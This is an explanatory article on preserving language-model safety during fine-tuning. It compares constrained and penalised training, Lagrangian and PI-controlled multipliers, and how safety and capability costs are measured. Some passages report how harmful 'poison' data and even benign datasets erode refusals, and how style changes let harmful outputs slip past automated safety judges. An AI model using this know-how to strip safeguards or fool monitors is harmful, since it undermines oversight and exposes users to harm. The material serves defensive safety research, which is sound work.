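# Keeping language models safe during fine-tuning: constraints, penalties and what each costs in capability

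## How fine-tuning weakens safety and how the two sides are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, usually several billion numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, after which it can continue almost any document, including a harmful one. For safety, they then train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or they collect judgements about which of two answers is better and adjust the weights to favour the preferred kind. The resulting aligned model follows ordinary instructions and declines most harmful ones.

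Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. A company that wants a model for tax questions or for its own code will usually start from an aligned model and train it on examples of that work. This can undo the model's refusals of harmful requests, even when nobody intends it. Researchers have proposed two broad kinds of remedy. Constraints limit some quantity, such as how far the weights drift, while penalties add a weighted safety term to the loss, the number that training reduces. Either may reduce capability, so comparing them requires measuring both safety and capability, which is difficult.

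Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix $W$. LoRA replaces $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is $4{,}096 \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times 4{,}096$. With $r = 8$, the addition has 65,536 trainable numbers, against about 16.8 million in $W$. Over a whole model, the trainable share is typically below 1% (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). The rank $r$ restricts the directions in which the layer can change, but not how far it can move in those directions.

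### The loss on an example

Training needs a number for how badly the model does on each example. For a prompt $x$ and a desired answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the standard choice is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. Take a three-token answer whose tokens get probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.1, and the loss is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the product becomes 0.648 and the loss falls to 0.43.

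The average over the fine-tuning data is the task loss. The same average over safety data, such as harmful prompts paired with refusals, is the safety loss. Here "safety loss" means this number, not a decline in the model's safety. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces only the task loss. The developer watches that number, but it doesn't measure refusals, so the weights can drift in ways that damage refusals without affecting it.

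### How far safety falls

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated that fine-tuning can weaken safety, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5. The share of responses with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly, another general-purpose dataset, weakened both models' safety slightly less.

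Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. With LoRA, Llama's unsafe share was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000, so LoRA seems to delay the problem more than prevent it.

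Researchers still debate why harmless data weakens safety. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets its safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. The evidence of Guo and colleagues counts against outright forgetting. When they copied the final layer's internal state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, they recovered 96.9% of the aligned model's margin of refusal words over compliance words. Ten safety examples were also enough to bring the rate of unsafe answers back to zero after the 100-example run. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions and found far less harm than with the original answers. The harm therefore comes mainly from something new in the content or format of the data,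 not from the training procedure itself.

Fine-tuning weakens safety more when the data includes harmful examples, whose share of the data is called the poison ratio. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) safety-trained a Llama-2 model and then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. After fine-tuning on clean data, the model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful prompts. This rose to 76.7%, 83.3% and 84.8% at poison ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The rate with clean maths data was already so high that it had little room to rise. On a film-review task, the rate rose from 6.2% with clean data to 78.3% at a poison ratio of 0.1.

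Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always lower safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe after five passes over the data as before, and that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that started with poor safety improved. Results can differ even when the model family, size and dataset are the same. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial drop in safety for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same family and size on the same dataset and saw harmful responses rise from 5.1% to 6.9%. Differences in training settings, such as learning rate, and in measurement may each explain part of the gap.

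### Measuring safety

The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing, as judged by a classifier. "Attack" is a misnomer for most of the work on harmless fine-tuning, where the test prompts are plain requests. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes the attack success rate as the most widely used safety metric but adds that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a success. A harmful score is based on what the responses contain rather than whether the model complied, and is the share that a moderation classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, flags as unsafe. Researchers use these names inconsistently. Alssum and colleagues use Llama Guard for what they call an attack success rate, and the "harmfulness score" of Qi and colleagues is the average of the 1-to-5 grades.

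A model can comply with a harmful request without producing harmful text. When Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama model for insults to use at a family dinner, it produced a bland sentence about the economy. Their refusal classifier counted this as compliance, but a toxicity tool scored the text 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Position* (2025) points out that many judges, by default, wrongly count any response that is not a refusal as a successful attack.

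Moderation classifiers can mislabel broken text as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on ARC, a multiple-choice science dataset in which every answer is one letter. Some of the models then answered harmful prompts with single letters too, and Llama Guard flagged many of these replies as unsafe. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's harmfulness score rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after this training, although much of the damage was to its ability to write sentences. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity (how improbable the text is according to a second language model) alongside any safety score.

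The judges also make errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges on 6,442 human-verified samples and found them only slightly better than chance on average. That test used adversarial attacks, which can exploit a judge's mistakes, so the figure probably overstates the error on ordinary prompts. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of responses could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by as much as 0.24. This result is more worrying here because fine-tuning changes style almost by definition.

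Even with a perfect judge, a model's measured safety would depend on the choice of prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GSM8K was safer than the original on the SORRY-Bench benchmark but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent.

### Why a lower loss on refusals is not fewer harmful answers

The safety loss, which training already computes, can't reliably replace the judges, because it adds up over all the tokens of a refusal, while the first few tokens largely settle whether the model refuses at all. For example, in a refusal of 20 tokens, one model might give the first token a probability of 0.05 and each of the other 19 a probability of 0.99, for a loss of about 3.2. Another might give the first token 0.9 and the rest 0.8 each, for a loss of about 4.3. The first model has the lower loss but starts the refusal only 5% of the time, compared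 with 90% for the second.

Guo and colleagues found evidence that the opening of a response strongly affects safety. They made fine-tuned Llama models begin each response with a fixed apology, without changing the weights. The attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% for a model with light additional safety training and from 59.6% to 2.1% for one with much more.

The safety loss also depends on the dataset's particular wording and prompts. It can be high for a safe model that declines politely in different words, and low for a model that has memorized the dataset's refusals but still answers other kinds of harmful prompts. Some "safety" datasets also contain few refusals. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) computes its safety loss on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers by GPT-4. Its experiments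 show how two losses trade off against each other, but they include no count of harmful answers.

### Three kinds of capability cost

The capability lost to a safety measure is the difference in performance between fine-tuning without it and fine-tuning with it. Suppose an aligned model solves 46% of maths problems, and fine-tuning raises this to 68% without the measure and 60% with it. The loss is 8 percentage points, even though the model has improved by 14.

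The most obvious drawback of safety constraints and penalties is that the model learns the new task less well. This is measured by task accuracy, the share of held-out test questions the model answers correctly. Accuracy also depends on format, because a script usually extracts the final answer and can mark a correct answer wrong if its layout is unusual. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from the model learning the expected layout.

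Fine-tuning can also weaken general skills, which task accuracy does not measure. The usual check is a broad exam such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects. Scores can fall even without any safety constraint. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MMLU score from 68.6% to 28.0%, while LoRA left it at 65.3%. A method that limits changes to the weights may therefore do worse than plain fine-tuning on the new task but better on other tasks. Multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of whether the model still writes coherent prose.

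Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Researchers test for it with prompt collections such as XSTest and OR-Bench and report the share refused. A safety benchmark alone cannot detect the problem, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A low over-refusal rate is not necessarily a good sign either. In a test by Alssum and colleagues, an unprotected model refused only 1.3% of harmless prompts after maths training at a poison ratio of 0.1, because it refused hardly anything. Models trained with three protective methods in the same test refused between 3.0% and 18.0%.

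### Reading a trade-off curve

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with method A and gets an attack success rate of 10% and a task accuracy of 60%. A second model, made with method B, has 20% and 70%. A is safer, B is more capable, and the two pairs of numbers do not determine which method is better. Perhaps A was simply set to be stricter. Most methods have some adjustable strength, and running each at several strengths gives more to go on (all figures are invented):

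| Strength | Method A: attack success / accuracy | Method B: attack success / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% / 71% | 20% / 70% |
| Medium | 20% / 66% | 10% / 65% |
| Strong | 10% / 60% | 5% / 58% |

Joining the points for one method gives its trade-off curve. Methods can then be compared by their accuracy at the same attack success rate, or by their attack success rate at the same accuracy. At an attack success rate of 20%, B has 70% accuracy and A has 66%. At 10%, B has 65% and A has 60%. B is better throughout the range that both curves cover, which the original pairs did not show. Real curves can also cross, and then the better method depends on how many harmful answers are acceptable.

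The accuracy loss attributed to a safety method can depend heavily on which version of the method is reported. SafeLoRA, for example, alters a LoRA update after training to bring it closer to the aligned model's behaviour. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, Vishnubhotla and colleagues report 68.5% accuracy and a 6.9% harmful score with plain LoRA. The safest SafeLoRA version reduced the harmful score to 2.5%, but its accuracy was 49.7%, about 19 points lower than plain LoRA's. The most accurate version had a harmful score of 3.2% and an accuracy of 67.8%, less than one point lower than plain LoRA's.

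Researchers can trace a curve of safety against capability by varying a penalty's weight, as Chen and colleagues did with five values, or by varying the amount of training. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares six training objectives at different amounts of training. Attack success rates were similar across the objectives at 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens but differed widely at 200,000 to 400,000, so a comparison using only the smaller amounts would have missed the difference. A curve of attack success against task accuracy also leaves out over-refusal and general skills, which need separate curves.

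Random variation makes every point imprecise. Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning run, changing only the random seed, and the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. In the invented table, a lucky swing of that size would put A's medium setting at 11% and 66%, almost the same as B's.

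## Constraints and penalties: what each asks for, and when they give the same model

A constraint on the safety loss and a penalty on it often produce the same model if the penalty has the right weight. In some problems, however, no weight reproduces the constrained model.

### The two training problems

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $L_{\text{task}}(\theta)$ for the task loss and $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$ for the safety loss. The constrained problem is

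$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Weights that meet the limit are feasible, and the solution is the feasible set of weights with the lowest task loss. The penalised problem is

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

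where the developer chooses the penalty coefficient $\lambda \ge 0$ before training. This formula has no $\varepsilon$ in it, so the safety loss can end up anywhere.

Some researchers measure the safety loss relative to the aligned model. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, subtract the aligned model's loss from the fine-tuned model's loss on each safety example, so a positive difference means that fine-tuning has made the desired safe answer less likely. In the constrained problem, this only shifts the threshold. If the aligned model's average safety loss is 1.2, allowing a rise of 0.1 is the same as setting $\varepsilon = 1.3$. The solution to the penalised problem stays the same, because subtracting a constant from a loss does not change which model minimises it.

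Chen and colleagues define two constraints for language models. Their alignment loss constraint is the constrained problem above, with the safety loss computed on proxy safety data because developers often keep the original alignment data private. Their alignment parameter constraint limits the weights instead:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

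where $\theta_s$ is the aligned model and $\lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert$ is the distance between the two sets of weights, for example the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. This version needs no safety data. It relies on the premise that a model close to the aligned one will behave like it.

Chen and colleagues state both problems as constraints but train with fixed penalties. They minimise $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}$ in one case and $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert^2$ in the other, and they treat a larger $\lambda$ as equivalent to a smaller threshold $\varepsilon$. Neither objective includes $\varepsilon$, so training does not prevent the model from exceeding it.

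### What a method restricts and how it enforces the restriction

The word "constraint" can refer to the quantity a method restricts or to the way it enforces the restriction. These are separate choices, and almost any combination is possible.

A method can restrict the safety loss itself, the model's outputs, or changes to its weights or activations (the intermediate numbers that each layer computes). Methods that restrict outputs usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one model's probabilities for the possible answers differ from another's. Weights are easy to monitor but only loosely related to behaviour, since a small change to some weights can do more damage than a large change to others.

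A limit can apply to an average or to individual examples. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) requires the probability of a refusal to stay above one threshold on every harmful prompt and below another on every harmless prompt. A limit on the average could be met even if a few refusals were badly damaged, as long as many others stayed intact. Entesari and Fazlyab take an intermediate approach and limit the share of safety examples that get much worse.

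As for enforcement, a fixed penalty is the simplest option. A variant penalises only violations, for example by minimising

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \gamma \, \max(0,\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \varepsilon)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The extra term is zero whenever the model meets the limit. *Constrained domain adaptation for Image segmentation* (2019) uses a penalty of this kind for networks that label the regions of an image, and notes that it is simple but does not guarantee that the model will meet the limit. Training usually stops slightly past the limit, because the penalty has no slope at the limit itself and so cannot balance the pull of the task there.

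The Lagrangian method keeps the weighted sum but raises $\lambda$ while the model violates the limit and lowers $\lambda$ while the model is within it. Projection moves the weights back inside the allowed set after each step. This is easy for a limit on distance. If the weights are 1.25 times as far from $\theta_s$ as the limit permits, dividing every weight's change from $\theta_s$ by 1.25 puts them exactly on the boundary. No such formula exists for the nearest weights with an acceptable safety loss, so Entesari and Fazlyab instead project each update, removing just enough of it to stop safety from deteriorating too quickly.

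The table below classifies some named methods by these two choices. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) penalises the KL divergence from a reference model, with a weight that rises when a separate predictor indicates that harmful output is likely. That weight doesn't respond to a stated limit on the divergence, so this isn't a Lagrangian method. Safe RLHF and primal-dual DPO both train on human preferences, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how each limits the expected "cost" of the answers, a score for harmfulness. TPGM (trainable projected gradient method) is a general fine-tuning technique, not designed for safety. According to Towards AI's *Boost your fine tuning performance with TPGM*, it learns how far the model's weights may move by checking performance on validation data.

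| Method | What it restricts | How it enforces the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment loss constraint (Chen and colleagues) | Average safety loss on proxy data | Fixed penalty |
| Alignment parameter constraint (Chen and colleagues) | Distance of the weights from the aligned model | Fixed penalty |
| *Learning to Stay Safe* | Difference in outputs from a reference model | Penalty with a weight that follows predicted harm |
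| Safe RLHF, primal-dual DPO | Expected cost of the answers | Lagrangian method |
| Hounie and colleagues | Probability of refusal on each prompt | Lagrangian method with a quadratic term and a separate λ for each example |
| TPGM | Distance of the weights from the pre-trained model | Projection of the weights |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Share of safety examples that worsen past a threshold | Projection of each update |

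### A case where a penalty matches the constraint

Suppose a model has only one weight, $\theta$. Its task loss is $(\theta - 1)^2$, lowest at $\theta = 1$, and its safety loss is $\theta^2$, lowest at $\theta = 0$. The developer sets the limit on the safety loss at 0.04.

The limit allows values of $\theta$ from −0.2 to 0.2. The task loss falls as $\theta$ approaches 1, so the best allowed value is 0.2, with a task loss of 0.64. The penalised loss, $(\theta - 1)^2 + \lambda \theta^2$, is lowest where its slope is zero, at $\theta = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 4$ this is also 0.2, so the two methods produce the same model.

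Now suppose the developer fine-tunes on a new dataset for which the task loss is $(\theta - 2)^2$. The constraint still gives $\theta = 0.2$. The penalty with $\lambda = 4$ gives $\theta = 2/(1+4) = 0.4$ and a safety loss of 0.16, four times the limit. The penalised model would look better if the developer compared only task loss, which is 2.56 against 3.24, but its advantage comes entirely from breaking the limit. The penalty now gives the same model as the constraint only when $\lambda = 9$.

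The penalty can also be too strict. If the best value for the task is 0.1, that value already meets the limit, so the constraint has no effect. The penalty with $\lambda = 4$ still pulls $\theta$ down to 0.02, which sacrifices some task performance for more safety than the developer asked for. The following table gives the safety loss under each method, including a penalty on violations only with $\gamma = 100$.

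| Method | Task optimum at 0.1 | Task optimum at 1 | Task optimum at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint, limit 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 4 | 0.0004 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Penalty on violations only, γ = 100 | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.072 |

With the violation-only penalty, the safety loss exceeds the limit in two of the three cases, but it varies much less than with the fixed penalty when the task changes. A larger $\gamma$ brings the safety loss closer to the limit. With $\gamma = 1{,}000$ and the task optimum at 1, it is about 0.042.

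The matching value of $\lambda$ is the rate at which the lowest possible task loss falls as the limit $\varepsilon$ rises. For the original task, this lowest loss is $(1-\sqrt{\varepsilon})^2$. Its slope at $\varepsilon = 0.04$ is −4, so raising the limit by 0.001 would lower the task loss by about 0.004. For the task with its optimum at 2, the slope at the same limit is −9. A developer would have to know this slope, which depends on the task data, to choose the right $\lambda$ in advance.

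The effect of a given $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the task loss. Doubling the task loss to $2(\theta-1)^2$ leaves the constrained solution unchanged, but the penalty with $\lambda = 4$ now gives $\theta = 1/3$ and a safety loss of 0.11. Something similar can happen in real fine-tuning when a new dataset has longer answers, because the loss on an answer is summed over its tokens.

The two methods can agree in this example because both losses are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, prove a general version. At the constrained solution, under standard conditions, the slopes of the two losses balance for some value $\lambda^*$:

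$$\nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta^*) + \lambda^* \nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*) = 0.$$

The weighted sum with $\lambda = \lambda^*$ is therefore flat at $\theta^*$. A convex function has its minimum wherever it is flat, so $\theta^*$ also solves the penalised problem.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) applies this equivalence to language models. It first computes the best multiplier for a safety constraint from an explicit formula, then trains once with that multiplier held fixed. The training is the same as with an ordinary fixed penalty, except that the coefficient is calculated from the constraint's limit instead of guessed.

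### A case where no penalty works

If training finds the true minimum, a penalised model is always the solution to some constrained problem. Suppose that penalised training ends with a safety loss of 0.16. If other weights had a lower task loss and a safety loss no higher than 0.16, their weighted sum of the two losses would also be lower, and training would have ended there. The model therefore has the lowest task loss possible under a safety-loss limit of 0.16, although the developer couldn't have known that limit before the run.

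Going from a chosen limit to a coefficient can be impossible. Ramirez and colleagues demonstrate this with an example in which the model again has a single weight, $x$, between 0 and $\pi/2$:

$$\min_x \; \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\cos x$ is the task loss and $\sin x$ is the safety loss. As $x$ increases, the task loss falls and the safety loss rises, so the solution is the largest $x$ for which $\sin x \le \varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this is $x = \pi/6$, or about 0.52, where the task loss is about 0.87.

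The penalised version minimises $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$. The graph of this sum curves downward throughout the range from $x = 0$ to $x = \pi/2$, so the minimum is always at an end. The sum equals 1 at $x = 0$ and $\lambda$ at $x = \pi/2$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, training goes to $x = \pi/2$, where the safety loss is 1, twice the limit. If $\lambda$ is above 1, training goes to $x = 0$, where the safety loss is 0 but the task loss is at its highest. If $\lambda = 1$, the two ends tie.

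Setting $\lambda$ to about 0.58, the value that balances the slopes at $\pi/6$, does not help. The weighted sum is flat at the model the developer wants, but that point is a maximum, not a minimum. The sum is 1.15 there, compared with 1 at one end and 0.58 at the other.

A graph with the safety loss on the horizontal axis and the task loss on the vertical axis makes the reason clearer. Each choice of $x$ is a point on the graph, and together the points form the trade-off curve. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope $-\lambda$, and a lower sum means a lower line. Minimising the sum means sliding the line down to the lowest position where it still touches the curve. If the curve sags toward the origin, as in the $(\theta-1)^2$ example, changing $\lambda$ tilts the line and moves the point of contact smoothly along the curve. In the sine and cosine example, the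 curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, so the line always touches one of its ends last.

A weighted sum can reach only the points of the curve that lie on its convex envelope, which has the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the curve. Wherever the string leaves the curve, the constraint has solutions that no fixed $\lambda$ can find. Degrave and Korshunova, whose work inspired the sine and cosine example, compare this effect in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021) to a pebble that rolls down a tilted plane and always ends in a corner. They add that a curve may have both sagging and bulging stretches. A small change in $\lambda$ can then make the result jump from one sagging stretch to another.

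### Whether language models have this problem

The vertical distance between the trade-off curve and the string is the duality gap. In the sine and cosine example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the curve is at 0.87 and the string at 0.50, so the gap is 0.37. In the convex example, the gap is zero. A neural network's losses are not convex in its weights, so a gap is possible, but there are reasons to expect a small one in large networks.

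*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) points out that the usual loss is convex in the model's outputs, though not in the weights. Suppose model A has a safety loss of 0.2 and a task loss of 1.0, and model B has the reverse. A third model that gives every answer the average of A's and B's probabilities would have safety and task losses of 0.6 or lower, because the negative logarithm of an average is never more than the average of the negative logarithms. If the network can represent this third model, its trade-off curve can't rise above the straight line between A and B.

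*Everywhere Learning* (2026) bounds the gap by how closely the network can approximate such mixtures, so a more flexible network has a smaller bound. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) extends the argument to losses that are not convex even in the network's outputs. Under mild conditions, the gap is zero for a model that could represent any function, but a finite network and finite data each add an error.

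Degrave and Korshunova argue that convexity in the outputs isn't enough reassurance, because the curve that matters is the one the actual weights can achieve, and proving anything about that curve is hopeless for a neural network. This is compatible with the theory, which gives an upper bound that shrinks as networks become more flexible. But they are right that nobody can verify the curve's shape for a particular model. Fine-tuning may also use less flexibility than the model's size suggests. A LoRA run adjusts under 1% of the weights and usually stays near its starting point, so it may not be able to reach the mixtures that the theory relies on.

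A fixed penalty can be hard to use even without a gap. If the curve is convex but nearly straight, a small change in $\lambda$ moves the solution a long way. Some coefficient gives the desired safety loss, but it lies in a narrow range that the developer has to find.

### How the Lagrangian method adjusts λ

The Lagrangian method works with the expression

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \,(L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \varepsilon).$$

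Training lowers this expression by changing $\theta$ and raises it by changing $\lambda$. If the model violates the limit, the bracket is positive and increasing $\lambda$ can make the expression arbitrarily large, so the expression stays low only if $\theta$ meets the limit. If the model is strictly within the limit, the bracket is negative and the best $\lambda$ is zero.

In practice, each training step has two parts. The method first measures the safety loss and updates the coefficient,

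$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,(L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_t) - \varepsilon)\bigr),$$

and then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted sum with the new $\lambda$. The number $\eta$ is the dual step size, which controls how quickly $\lambda$ reacts.

In the $(\theta-1)^2$ example, suppose training starts at $\theta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, with $\eta = 1$ and a step size of 0.05 for $\theta$. The safety loss is 1, which is 0.96 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.96. The slope of the weighted sum is then 1.92, and $\theta$ falls by 0.05 × 1.92, to 0.904. At the next step the safety loss is 0.817, $\lambda$ rises to 1.74, and $\theta$ falls to 0.757. The increases in $\lambda$ shrink as the violation does, and the process settles at $\lambda = 4$ and $\theta = 0.2$. If the task optimum moves to 2, the same settings lead to $\lambda = 9$, and $\theta$ is again 0.2.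 With $\eta = 0$, $\lambda$ stays fixed, so a fixed penalty is a special case of the Lagrangian method.

The method's weakness is that $\lambda$ reacts late. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) explains that $\lambda$ is a running total of past violations. After a long period above the limit, $\lambda$ stays large for some time even once the model meets the limit. During that time, training pushes the safety loss far below the limit, which worsens performance on the task. Eventually $\lambda$ becomes too small to enforce the limit, the model violates it again, and the cycle repeats.

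These cycles may not die out on a trade-off curve that bulges outward. In a follow-up post, *How we can make machine learning algorithms tunable*, Degrave and Korshunova show the plain method oscillating along such a curve without settling. They also warn that stopping at a good moment can make the method look more successful than it is. When Ramirez and colleagues ran plain updates on the sine and cosine problem, the result either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at an end of the range.

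The remedy is damping, which makes $\lambda$ respond to the trend in the violation as well as to its size. If $v_t$ is the current violation, $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_t) - \varepsilon$, the damped update is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\, v_t + \omega\,(v_t - v_{t-1})\bigr),$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength of the damping. Suppose that $\eta = 1$ and $\omega = 2$, and that the violation has just fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. The plain update would raise $\lambda$ by 0.3. The damped update changes it by 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so $\lambda$ begins to fall before the model reaches the limit and is less likely to overshoot. Engineers call this PI (proportional-integral) control and use the same principle in thermostats and cruise control.

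Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that when each change to $\lambda$ accompanies a single ordinary training step, damped updates have the same possible end points as the augmented Lagrangian method, an older technique that adds a quadratic penalty on violations to the weighted sum. The penalty curves the sum upward around the limit. In the sine and cosine example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, adding $\frac{c}{2}(\sin x - 0.5)^2$ turns the local maximum at $\pi/6$ into a local minimum once $c$ exceeds about 1.54. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct solution with damping at every limit they tested.

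This is why changing $\lambda$ is not enough on its own when the curve bulges outward: even at the right value of $\lambda$, the desired model is not a minimum of the plain weighted sum. Degrave and Korshunova object to methods that compute the ideal $\lambda$ in advance and hold it fixed, because on a bulging curve training can fail to enforce the limit at all. Hounie and colleagues use the augmented version for language models for the same reason, and report that it outperformed the plain one on their tasks.

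Damping adds another setting to choose. According to Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, more damping reduces oscillation, but too much can make the training problem badly conditioned, which slows progress. A poor choice wastes time or prevents the run from settling, but it does not change the limit the method is meant to reach.

### How much tuning each method needs

Ramirez and colleagues compared the effort involved by training a classifier on 400 artificial points, 200 from each of two classes. They required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. Without the requirement, that average was about 50% and the classifier was almost perfectly accurate, so the requirement conflicted with the task.

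The experiment used the same 20 numbers, zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100, first as penalty coefficients and then as dual step sizes for the Lagrangian method. No penalty coefficient brought the average within one percentage point of the 70% target. The 14 smallest left it between 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The Lagrangian method reached the target with the 15 largest step sizes and failed with the other five, one of which was zero and could not have worked.

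| Setting | Average probability (target: at least 70%) | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty coefficient 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| Penalty coefficient 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Penalty coefficient 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% |
| Lagrangian method, 15 of 20 step sizes | 69.9–70.0% | 84.3% |

The accuracy gap, 84% against 74%, makes the penalty look worse than it is. The coefficient of 2.15 came closest to the target on a coarse grid, but it lost accuracy partly because it overshot by five points. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that a finer search might well find a suitable coefficient between 1 and 2.15. The test shows that the Lagrangian method works across a wide range of settings, whereas a penalty coefficient is useful only within a narrow range. The test also used a linear classifier with 400 training points, a much smaller and simpler case than a language model.

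Their second test measured how many training runs it takes to find a coefficient. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most half of its connections. A systematic search took seven complete runs and ended with a coefficient of 0.221 and 50.5% of the connections in use. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 99.96% and 100% in every run, so a poor coefficient missed the target here but hardly affected the task. The Lagrangian method lengthened a single run by 1.6% in this test and by 5.2% in the classification test. Training seven times is a serious expense for a large language model, though not for this network, which trains in eight minutes.

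Ramirez and colleagues also argue that fixed penalties weaken accountability. Lowering $\lambda$ relaxes a requirement just as much as raising $\varepsilon$, but less openly, because it can pass for routine tuning. This argument is convincing when a regulator or customer has set the requirement. But a developer can address most of this concern by publishing a limit, training with several values of $\lambda$ and rejecting every model that breaks the limit, which amounts to using penalties to solve the constrained problem by trial and error.

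### The case for fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues limit their claim to non-negotiable requirements, and they list several arguments for keeping the penalty. A penalty may describe the goal better if, for example, a developer wants fewer harmful answers but has no particular threshold in mind. Any value of $\varepsilon$ would then be arbitrary, and so would the line it draws between acceptable and unacceptable models.

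In much of safety fine-tuning, the limit is hard to interpret. A limit on memory use has an obvious meaning, but a limit of 0.04 on the safety loss does not correspond to any known share of harmful answers. Developers may therefore have to find $\varepsilon$ by trial and error, just as they would $\lambda$. Steering vectors, for example, change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, which can weaken its refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) restores safety while limiting how much each vector's intended effect can change. It uses the Lagrangian method to avoid setting two penalty coefficients for every vector and strength, but it still picks one of the two limits by experiment, as the smallest value that brings safety back near its original level.

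Fixed penalties are also easy to use because a single loss works with standard training software, and moderate tuning gives an acceptable result in many applications. Ramirez and colleagues agree but argue that the Lagrangian method can use most of the same software, and that an acceptable trade-off can still fail to meet a requirement.

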